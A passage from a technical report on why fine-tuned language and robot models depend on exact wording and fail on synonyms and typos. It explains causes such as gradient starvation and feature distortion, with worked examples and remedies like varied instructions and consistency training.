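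Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, trace the problem to training data in which each arrangement of objects usually comes with only one task, so a model can infer the task from the image without using the instruction. If k tasks share a scene, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most 1/k of them. They added 59 new tasks to existing scenes and changed only the instruction. π0.5 completed 93.8 per cent of the original tasks and 21.4 per cent of the new ones. On the 13 tasks that changed where the object should go, it failed all 260 attempts. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model had never practised the required movements in that scene, since fine-tuning on one new task raised success on it from about 4 to 90 per cent.

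π0.5 therefore shows both faults defined at the start. It can fail when "stove" becomes "hot plate", although the task is the same, and it can repeat an old movement when the instruction asks for something new. Data with one task per scene and one wording per task encourage both, because training never penalizes a model for reading only the picture or for recognizing only the usual phrase.

LIBERO-Para, the paraphrase test used for some of the robot rankings discussed earlier, gives more evidence of the first fault. In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to the phrasings seen in fine-tuning. None of the models tested by Wang and colleagues had trained on the paraphrases, and even the model with the smallest loss dropped 15.7 points. The overall score can't show which changed words cause the losses, because most of the instructions change both the action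 and the object. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of the 4,092 instructions change both, and only 259 change the object alone.

Some of the rewordings in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) also combine several changes. The paper's example of a typing error misspells "ramekin" and restructures the sentence to begin with "what i want is", so either change could cause a failure.

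A developer testing a robot, or any agent that receives input besides the user's words, should try a blank instruction and a request for a different object in the same scene, in addition to paraphrases.

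## Why a fine-tuned model comes to depend on exact words

The household agents that passed over a "book" when the instruction said "novel" could usually match the two words when asked directly, so missing vocabulary explains only some of their failures. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and more than one can apply to the same model. These causes would produce different failures and need different remedies, so it helps developers to find out which ones apply.

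### A keyword that leaves little to learn

Training changes a model's weights only to the extent that the model is still wrong. If the model can already get the right answer from one word, little error remains, so training does little to teach it that word's synonyms.

A classifier with two labels, cancellation and refund, shows how this happens. Let x₁ be 1 if a message contains "cancel", −1 if it contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ do the same for "end" and "money back". The probability of cancellation is:

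p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Both weights start at zero. After a cancellation message, training with learning rate η changes them by:

Δw₁ = η(1 − p)x₁ and Δw₂ = η(1 − p)x₂

Refund messages have the mirror-image effect. Suppose that every training message contains "cancel" or "refund", and none contains "end" or "money back". With a learning rate of 0.1 and each update averaged over all the messages, training goes as follows:

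| Updates | Weight of "cancel" | Probability of the right label (%) | Remaining error (1 − p) | Weight of "end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 61 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 99 | 0.01 | 0 |

The weight of "end" never moves because x₂ is always zero, so "end my subscription" still gets a probability of 50 per cent.

Adding the synonym to the data helps much more if the keyword is missing from the same message. Suppose "end" appears in 5 per cent of the cancellation messages, always alongside "cancel", and "money back" appears in the same way alongside "refund". After 1,000 updates, a message with only "end" gets 55 per cent. If "end" replaces "cancel" in those training messages, a message with only "end" gets 82 per cent, because the model still gets those training messages wrong after it has learned the keyword.

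*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. The gradient sets the size and direction of each update to the network. In the paper's analysis, when every example of a class has one feature and only a fraction have a second, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Likewise, a network trained on pictures in which cats and dogs differed in brightness learned the brightness and failed to learn details such as whiskers, although they were still in the pictures.

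*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves more generally that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The paper also describes a small network trained to separate two groups of points. When a slight shift made it possible to divide the groups with a straight line, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and standard safeguards against overfitting made no difference, so the company shouldn't expect ordinary changes of settings to remove a keyword shortcut.

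Language models share weights across words, and pretraining gives "cancel" and "end" similar internal representations, so an update for one partly applies to the other. We can crudely include this in the example by counting "end" as a fraction s of "cancel". After 1,000 updates, "end" gets 94 per cent if s is 0.6 but only 61 per cent if s is 0.1. On this account, close synonyms should mostly still work after narrow training, and indirect phrasings should fail.

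The evidence from text is mixed. Retraining on synonyms removed most of the drop in accuracy that Gan and colleagues had found in their database model, as starvation predicts. But adding copies with capital letters to the training data also improved the air-travel classifier's handling of synonyms, which starvation doesn't explain.

Gradient starvation applies to words that vary with the answer, such as "cancel". An instruction that appears in every example can't distinguish one label from another, so its wording can't serve as a shortcut. Choi's results with a single repeated instruction are therefore less of a problem for this explanation than they seem.

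The company can test for starvation with two extra training runs. One adds 200 messages that contain both "cancel" and one of its synonyms, and the other adds 200 in which a synonym replaces "cancel". If starvation is the main cause, the second run should improve accuracy on reworded messages far more than the first.

### Features that change only for familiar inputs

Fine-tuning may also damage useful features that the model already has. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network with two linear layers:

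f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x into features, and the output layer v turns the features into an answer. Pretraining has already made B good, but v is new and starts at zero or at random values. For a training example with the correct answer y and an error e = y − vᵀBx, the updates are proportional to:

change in B: e v xᵀ

change in v: e Bx

If a direction u is at right angles to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so training never changes Bu, the features of an input in that direction. But training does change v, which applies to every input, including those unlike anything in the training data.

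In a small invented example, the input (1, 0) stands for a request with the word "cancel" and (0, 1) for the same request with "end". The network has one feature, "wants to stop", and pretraining has set it to 1 for both wordings. The correct score is 2 for both, v starts at zero, and the training data contain only the "cancel" wording. With very small training steps, the results are:

| What training changes | Feature for "cancel" | Feature for "end" | Output weight | Score for "cancel" | Score for "end" |
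|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both layers | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Output layer first, then both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three methods score "cancel" correctly, so accuracy on clean text doesn't distinguish them. When both layers train together, the feature for "cancel" grows and provides part of the improvement. The output weight therefore stops at 1.25, which is too small to score "end" correctly because the feature for "end" hasn't changed. Training the output layer first avoids this because it leaves no error to distort the features.

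Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are perfect, training only the output layer gives no error on unfamiliar inputs, while training the whole model, starting with a random output layer, gives some error at every point in training. Stopping early therefore can't eliminate the error.

They then trained deep networks on images and tested them on images from other sources. In one case, the training pictures showed black bears and sloth bears, and the new ones showed brown bears and polar bears. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

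| What training changed | Images like the training set | Images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The third method, *LP-FT*, trains only the output layer (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the model. It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten sets of unfamiliar images. The effect reversed, as the theory predicted, when the pretrained features were worse or the new images closely resembled the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning then beat output-layer training on new images, by 71 to 66 per cent in the first case and 92.3 to 82.7 per cent in the second.

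Direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

All these experiments use images, and text differs in two ways that matter. A BERT classifier normally gets a new, random output layer, as in the theory, but a chat model that writes "cancellation" uses an output layer that pretraining has already shaped, so fine-tuning should cause less distortion. A message with one word replaced by a synonym may also differ less from the training data than a picture of a different kind of bear does, in which case full fine-tuning could work better.

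*Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, includes a small comparison on text between full fine-tuning and training only the output layer. When the researchers removed or altered a shortcut feature in one test, a Qwen model changed 11 per cent of its answers after full fine-tuning and none after output-layer training. On another test, the model changed few or no answers after either kind of training, so the advantage of training only the output layer may be limited to certain data.

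The company can check for distortion by training only the output layer on its 4,000 messages and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning is more accurate on clean messages but less accurate on perturbed ones, distortion is a likely cause, and LP-FT is worth trying. If full fine-tuning is more accurate on both, the features probably needed to change.

### The answer format comes first

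A model learns what kind of answer to give before it learns which answer is right. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, to write "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, the model also replied "True" or "False" to 90 per cent of the trivia questions it was given, though each was preceded by a worked example. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two replies to more than 99 per cent of requests for a German translation.

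To separate format from content, the researchers shuffled the training labels. A model can learn from shuffled data that every answer is "True" or "False", but not when each is correct. The researchers then compared the gradients from the shuffled and real labels on the same inputs, using a score that is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The score was close to 1 at the start of training, so the first updates were almost entirely about format. After 400 steps, the score was about 0.2.

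In their remedy, *ProMoT*, developers first train a *soft prompt*, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input, while keeping the model fixed. The prompt learns most of the format. They then fix the prompt and train the model, and they remove the prompt when they use the model for another task. In one example, the models had to summarize a report of Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The original model named the British Grand Prix instead. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote only "True", while the model trained with ProMoT wrote that Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix.

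These experiments measure the loss of other abilities, not sensitivity to rewording. The company wants its classifier to produce only labels, so learning the format early does no harm by itself, but it matters if rewording the prompt makes the model give a different kind of answer.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ALERT*, fine-tuned OPT models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters on ten reasoning datasets, then tested them on 20 other datasets using five prompt templates. Scores varied more between templates after fine-tuning than before. Training on answers with explanations reduced the variation, but not to the level of the untuned models.

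Part of the problem was format. The models tuned without explanations scored lower than the untuned ones when answers had to match exactly, but higher when scoring ignored capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Four of the five templates also contained worked examples with explanations, which these models had not seen in training, so changing the template could change both the prompt's wording and the kind of answer it called for.

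*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar false alarm in models trained to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions scored about 3 points lower on common-sense questions. The models still had the ability and only expressed it differently in long answers, which made the drop look like forgetting.

If format causes the company's failures, many of the wrong answers will be invalid labels, and the model will be less sensitive to wording under likelihood scoring. Choi's ranking experiment used probabilities in a similar way, which may be one reason it found no such harm in the smaller models. The company can also ask each saved checkpoint 50 unrelated questions and count how many replies are category names. If that count rises rapidly early in training, it would show the same specialization that mT5 had.

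### Knowledge that survives but goes unused

A model can contain the information it needs and still fail to act on it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, published in August 2026, tested this in VLA-Adapter, a robot model with two parts. A pretrained language model, which fine-tuning barely changes, processes the instruction and the camera image. A second part, trained from scratch on demonstrations, turns the language model's output into movements.

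The researchers used ten tasks set in the same scene, so only the instruction showed which task to do. They first compared the robot's movement under each paraphrase with its movements under the ten standard instructions. For VLA-Adapter, the closest match was the correct task in 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For π0.5, the robot model that failed when "stove" became "hot plate", the figure was 94.1 per cent. With most paraphrases, the robot therefore moved towards the right task, though many attempts failed.

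They then ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase, replacing only the language features entering the last block of the movement part with those from the standard instruction. This raised the success rate from 60 to 96 per cent.

The paper takes this as proof that the language part keeps the task information and the movement part mishandles it. The swap alone doesn't prove this, because it gives the robot the features of the instruction it was trained on and would have worked even if the paraphrase had destroyed the information.

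A second experiment is more convincing because it only removes part of the language features. The researchers used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifts these features. When they removed those directions from the features on the other two tasks, successes rose from 11 to 18 in 20 attempts (55 to 90 per cent). The exact size of the gain is uncertain with so few attempts, but removing part of the features could hardly help unless the rest still identified the task. In a related measurement, removing the same number of random directions did not bring the robot's movements any closer to the standard ones.

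The movement part never learned to disregard these shifts because it had trained on only one wording per task. Its weakness therefore doesn't come from forgetting. The company's classifier could have the same fault if its output layer classifies the features of "cancel" correctly but not the slightly different features of "end".

### Forgetting that a little training can undo

Studies of factual memory also find that knowledge a model seems to have lost can survive. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent.

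To check whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly at that point, and 96 per cent at the end of the new training. The retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the ability to retrieve them when asked.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning small models on artificial tasks usually leaves the underlying abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A few steps of further training brought the old abilities back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha and colleagues recovered lost abilities by changing the prompt, without any training.

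Palit and colleagues explain how the training data determine whether forgetting is temporary. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, a vector that represents its subject:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is common to all the facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. If the new facts give errors with an average gradient δ, the model's internal state for every old fact moves at a rate of about −αδ. These states all move in the same direction, so the differences between them survive, but the shift makes answers that are common in the new data more likely and masks the others.

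When all the new answers came from one half of the possible answers, recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, then partly recovered, although training never returned to those facts. Because the network rescales its internal states, a large common shift in those states made the new facts harder to tell apart, so training reduced the shift once the network had learned them. Changes specific to each old fact built up more slowly and caused lasting loss. When the new answers came from both halves, recall showed only this slow decline and did not collapse.

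A dataset whose only outputs are a few category names resembles the first case, so narrow fine-tuning may hide more of what a model knows than it erases. But these experiments used facts about invented people and did not measure whether a model's grasp of synonyms returns in the same way.

The company can test this by adapting the recovery experiment. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that one to three passes over 50 to 100 examples are often enough to restore hidden knowledge. The company could briefly train its classifier on 100 reworded messages, then test it on synonyms absent from those messages. A large improvement would mean the model had kept its knowledge of the test synonyms.

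A control with a nonsense verb helps rule out other explanations. If the classifier also starts to label "blick my subscription" as a cancellation, it may have learned to choose that label whenever it sees "subscription". If accuracy improves only on the synonyms in the training messages, the model has learned those words but recovered little of its earlier ability to handle synonyms.

### One wrong letter, several unfamiliar tokens

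A typing error can split a familiar word into tokens that usually mean something else, and the model has to recover the intended word from them. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives examples from BERT, whose tokenizer takes the longest piece it recognizes at the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. "Nature" is a single token, but "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". "Rathee", a typo for "rather", becomes "rat" and "hee".

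In their experiment, replacing 5 per cent of the characters in film reviews with characters from neighbouring keys lowered BERT's score from 0.93 to 0.79, and replacing 10 per cent lowered it to 0.62. They altered the training reviews as well as the test reviews, so these figures don't measure how a model trained on clean text would perform. But they show that training on misspelled text isn't always enough to prevent a drop like this when the errors are frequent and random.

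A typo changes both a word's letters and how the word splits into tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by splitting correctly spelled words in unusual places, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At the best layer, Llama 2's internal state at the last piece matched the whole word for more than 80 per cent of these words, but for only about 40 per cent of words with a typo.

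In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks into random pieces without changing any letters. Three instruction-tuned models still kept between 73 and 93 per cent of their usual performance, so a large part of the harm from a typo comes from the wrong letter itself.

How text is split into tokens still matters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. When the text contained character errors, the model that reads one character at a time kept 70 per cent of its performance, while the three that read larger pieces kept 49 to 55 per cent. When words were missing, which barely changes the splitting, all four kept 85 to 90 per cent. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that keyboard typos broke up tokens two to three times as much as filler words did, and that filler words did little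 harm to accuracy.

Models can repair some of the damage from typos internally. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word. They kept only the definitions each model got right, then put one typo in an important word. Accuracy fell to 86 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and to 95 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

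They then switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons in the smaller model that responded most strongly to typos. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent on definitions with the typo and to 84 per cent on clean ones. The model's repair of typos therefore depends on neurons that also process ordinary text. Fine-tuning on clean text could disturb this repair, although the study didn't test this.

A small, clean dataset gives the model no practice with such repairs. If no training message contains "cancle", its pieces are in the same position as "end" in the first example, and the model can handle them only if that ability carries over from pretraining. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) shows how much practice can help. Before fine-tuning, a small model could tolerate corruption of 40 per cent of its input before its accuracy fell to half. After fine-tuning on half-corrupted sequences, it could tolerate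 90 per cent, and its accuracy on clean input fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. Training with 90 per cent corruption cut clean accuracy to 0.600. Pretrained language models also improved, most clearly on factual questions.

### An old weakness or a new one?

Models' weakness to typing errors mostly predates fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found it in base models before any instruction tuning. Their models coped better with realistic keyboard slips than with random errors, possibly because the pretraining text contained real typos. In *Rigel-Ladon*, random character edits also hurt the released model more than the fine-tuned one. A much simpler classifier using only weighted term counts lost less than 1 point on the same texts. The altered texts therefore still contained enough information to classify them, but the fine-tuned model had learned to use only part of it.

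Some kinds of fine-tuning make a model less sensitive to the form of its input. In *Broken Tokens?*, base models seemed to understand text split into unusual tokens, but they treated it as misspelled and imitated the mistakes, with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses removed most of this behaviour, because the model learned to answer a message without copying its style. A classifier gains less from learning this because it outputs only labels, which can't copy the style of the input.

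Dependence on exact words also begins in pretraining. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well base and instruction-tuned models distinguish paraphrases from sentences that share many words but differ in meaning. The two performed alike up to about the middle layers. The tuned models did better in later layers but still often failed when the wording was similar.

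Narrow tuning can make this inherited dependence worse. When the target object was in view under a different name, some of the tuned household agents took it less often than the untuned model did. The two-feature example suggests one way this could happen. Both words may influence the answer at first, and training then strengthens the influence of only one.

The company can find out which typing failures are new by running three versions of each message through the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned model: the original, a correctly spelled copy split into unusual tokens, and a copy with a typo that produces the same number of tokens. A failure on the second version suggests that the splitting is the cause, and a failure on the third alone suggests that the wrong letter is. If the starting checkpoint fails on the same messages, fine-tuning left the weakness in place. If both models get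 the original right but only the fine-tuned model fails on an altered copy, fine-tuning introduced the fault.

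## How to reduce the sensitivity in training and in use

The remedies differ most in how much extra work they require. Varying the instruction in the training data requires almost none, while training against a search for harmful wordings takes several times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Correcting messages before they reach the classifier needs no training but adds work to every message. Most remedies help more with some kinds of rewording than with others, and slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary messages. After trying one, the company should measure clean and perturbed accuracy again, and include a kind of rewording that the remedy did not use.

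### Varied instructions

If every training example has the same instruction, a program can replace it with a random choice from a list and leave the messages and labels alone. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, had ten language models write about 450 instructions per task, then randomly assigned 400 to training and 50 to testing. Training works as follows:

1. Draw an instruction at random from the training list.
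2. Combine it with the next example and update the model.
3. After K updates, draw a new instruction.
4. Go through the whole dataset T times in this way.

With 4,000 messages, one message per update and K = 4, the program makes 1,000 draws per pass, so each of the 400 instructions comes up about 2.5 times. Over three passes, a message will usually appear under three different instructions. This takes as many updates as ordinary fine-tuning, so the only extra work is writing the list.

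Wei and colleagues used LoRA to tune Llama 3 8B on five sets of common-sense and reading questions. The averages under the 50 test instructions were:

| Instructions in training | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2 | 8.38 |
| One, written by a person | 81.9 | 4.78 |
| One, chosen for its accuracy on the training set | 80.3 | 3.63 |
| 400, drawn at random | 87.6 | 1.57 |

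Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction lowered the deviation on all five datasets, and fine-tuning with varied instructions lowered it much further. These results support varying the instructions, but they contradict the paper's claim that fine-tuning on a fixed instruction undermines robustness.

The figure of 1.57 is also slightly off, since the five results behind it average 1.22. Those results come from different values of K. With K = 4 and three passes on every dataset, the average deviation is 1.34, which is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get without tuning K for each task. Ten good instructions usually gave most of the benefit.

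The same ten language models wrote both lists, so the test instructions may resemble the training ones more than an engineer's would. A stricter check would exclude one of the ten models' instructions, or all those phrased as questions, from training and then test on them. The model tuned on varied instructions finished the test in 1.0 hours, while the one tuned on the single human-written instruction took 4.8 hours because it wrote longer answers. Some of the improvement may come from a steadier answer format, which matters less for a classifier that outputs only a label.

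A list of paraphrases also does nothing to discourage a model from ignoring the instruction altogether, because a model that does so still gets every training example right. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, demonstrated this fault with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told it to use other names, such as 1 for up. Its success rate fell from 98 per cent to zero. When the instruction asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so it had ignored the new names.

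The researchers then gave the four moves random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. Success with unseen names rose to between 84 and 92 per cent. Success with the usual names fell from 98 to 91 per cent, although the abstract describes the remedy as harmless in that case. A Llama model lost only 1 point with the usual names, and both models improved on a card game under its usual rules. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoints partly by their results on the new names, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

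This test checks for the fault that Choi's paraphrased instructions could not reveal. It does not measure sensitivity to meaning-preserving rewording, because renaming the moves changes the correct output. The company can guard against this fault by including some training instructions that change the correct answer, for example by renaming the categories or asking only whether a message mentions a refund.

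Training length and model size can affect how well fine-tuning on narrow data carries over to other tasks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its instruction-following score had risen from 64.2 per cent before tuning to 68.9 per cent, and its programming score from 37.5 to 55.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. When the larger model was trained instead on short solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its programming score fell to 20.4.

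Ren and colleagues tested new subjects rather than new wordings, and a classifier that outputs one label may not have the same early dip. Their results are still a reason to test several checkpoints before concluding that varied instructions have failed.

### Correcting the scores of a finished model

In a study of 52 tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues, LoRA did not consistently improve robustness, even with varied prompts. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and proposes *debiasing*, which corrects the trained model's output scores without changing the model itself.

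The method relies on harmless changes shifting the scores in a consistent direction. Suppose typing errors lower the cancellation score by 1.2 on average and the refund score by 0.2. A cancellation request that would have scored 2.0 for cancellation and 1.3 for refund now scores 0.8 and 1.1, so the classifier picks refund. Adding the average losses back restores the right answer.

But the program adds the same amounts to clean messages. A correctly spelled refund request that scored 1.0 for cancellation and 1.5 for refund now scores 2.2 and 1.7, so the classifier labels it a cancellation. A more flexible version calculates a separate correction for each message from the model's internal features. It learns the correction from pairs of original and altered messages by ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula. It needs no labels and adds almost nothing to the running time,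 but the company must have access to the model's weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested this version on three models. The format changes altered the layout of the prompt. The text changes added typing errors, markup, invisible characters or lookalike letters. The average results, as percentages, were:

| Model and change | Accuracy lost to the change | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on clean accuracy |
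|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo, format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen, format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama, text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo, text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen, text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

For format changes, clean accuracy fell modestly. For text changes, Llama recovered about two thirds of a 21 per cent loss but lost 16 per cent of its clean accuracy, which is a poor trade-off unless most messages contain such changes. An extra setting in the regression can reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but it also makes the recovery smaller.

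The researchers used pretrained models with no narrow fine-tuning and kept only tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy. They tested the correction on layouts absent from the fitting data, but with the same kinds of text change. Synonyms are likely to be harder to correct this way. "Plane" pushed the air-travel classifier towards one particular wrong answer, and another synonym may push it towards a different one, so the average shift could be close to zero. The company can check this by fitting the correction on typing errors and testing it on synonyms.

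### Varied messages

When customers use words missing from the training data, the most direct remedy is to add them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoTinyVLA* for a small robot model whose training data contained only 40 different commands. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each command, with changes such as "grab" for "pick up", "cooktop" for "stove" and "would you mind" at the start. During training, a program replaced the command with a random paraphrase 80 per cent of the time, so each paraphrase made up 4 per cent of a command's appearances and the original 20 per cent.

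Without the paraphrases, success on reworded instructions was 12.3 points lower, but success under the benchmark's six other kinds of change, such as new lighting or camera angles, stayed the same. However, Lee and colleagues trained each version only once and did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. On long tasks with reworded instructions, the full model succeeded only 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for the best larger model.

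The database study by Gan and colleagues gives a better idea of how much clean accuracy falls. Training on synonyms raised accuracy by 11.7 points on reworded questions and lowered it by 1.9 points on the original ones.

Adding too many typing errors to the training data can ruin accuracy on clean input, as it did in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. The company can use the same realistic error rate as in its test set and leave digits and names unchanged, as it does there.

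Paraphrases cost more than typing errors because someone has to check their meaning. Checking 4,000 of them would cost around 4,000 euros at the price in *FLUKE*. Checking a sample of each kind of change is cheaper and shows which kinds are too unreliable to use. Messages from phone calls, emails and chats are even better because they come from real customers, though staff have to label them.

A reasonable first mixture for each pass is 50 per cent unchanged messages, 30 per cent paraphrases and 20 per cent messages with added typing errors. The paraphrases should often omit the usual keyword because, as the example of gradient starvation showed, a model learns little about "end" from messages that also contain "cancel".

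To find out whether the training has taught the classifier more than a list of words, the company can train three versions, leaving synonyms out of one, casual paraphrases out of another and typing errors out of the third. It then tests each version on the kind of change it wasn't trained on. If the version trained without synonyms handles them better than the original classifier does, training on paraphrases and typing errors has helped with synonyms too. If it handles them worse, that training has done harm.

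Published results on training with altered text are mixed. Training on copies in capital letters improved the air-travel classifier's accuracy on synonyms, but in the code study, training on altered descriptions made one of the stronger models more sensitive overall.

### Penalising different answers to the same message

Adding a reworded message to the data teaches the model its label. *Consistency training* goes further and penalises the model for treating the two versions differently. For a message x with the correct label y and a reworded copy x′, a common form of the loss is:

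L = −log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′))

The first term is the usual one for fine-tuning. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The developer sets the second term's weight, β.

Suppose the classifier gives cancellation 95 per cent and refund 5 per cent for the original, but 60 and 40 per cent for the copy. Both answers are right, so the problem doesn't show up in the accuracy. The first term is 0.05, while the second term, the divergence, is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.33. With β = 1, most of the training signal therefore comes from the disagreement. The second term doesn't depend on the label, so the company can also apply it to unlabelled messages. The model has to process two versions of every message, which roughly doubles the computation.

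A model that gives every message the same probabilities also has a divergence of zero. The first term prevents this on labelled data, but a large β can still make the model less responsive to real differences between messages.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to *reward models*, which score other models' answers so that developers can select or train on the best ones. They first tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from more than 95 per cent to 73 per cent. In a comparison of seven models, the one that ranked first on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

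For their remedy, they paraphrased each answer in a set of conversations and trained a reward model to give both versions similar scores. If R is the model's score, s the human score for answer y to prompt x, and y′ the paraphrase, the loss is:

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples. Each cell gives accuracy on original inputs, then on altered ones, in per cent:

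| Type of question | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

The penalty shrank the drop in all four rows, but it also lowered accuracy on the original inputs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. For chat, the model with the penalty is more accurate overall only if more than about 42 per cent of inputs are altered. For safety questions, the penalty lowered accuracy on both original and altered inputs, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original ones. The altered inputs include some that few users would produce, such as prompts in a simple cipher.

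The study offers some of the best evidence on whether training on one kind of change harms others. Training used only paraphrases, yet the average drop in accuracy under the other changes shrank in every group, from 15.9 to 8.3 points for chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 for reasoning. The results for paraphrases were less consistent, with the drop shrinking from 5.0 to 1.4 points for chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 for safety, but hardly moving for difficult chat and growing slightly for reasoning. Because the model with the penalty also had lower clean accuracy, it probably got fewer paraphrased questions right in difficult chat and reasoning. The company should therefore look at perturbed accuracy for each kind of change, as well as the drop.

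Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, or to pick answers for further training. Another language model chose the results from the reward model with the penalty in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. That language model had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide a more independent test.

### Longer answers

If the company also uses a model to draft replies, one changed fact can matter more than the similarity of the whole text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split a generated summary into U segments and compare the model's internal features for each segment under the original and altered inputs. If d_u is the difference for segment u, the penalty is:

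(1/U) Σ d_u + (1/β) log Σ exp(β d_u)

The first part is the average difference, and the second is close to the largest difference. If nine segments match exactly and the tenth differs by 0.5, the average is 0.05, but with β = 10 the second part is 0.51. Another term limits how large the LoRA matrices can grow.

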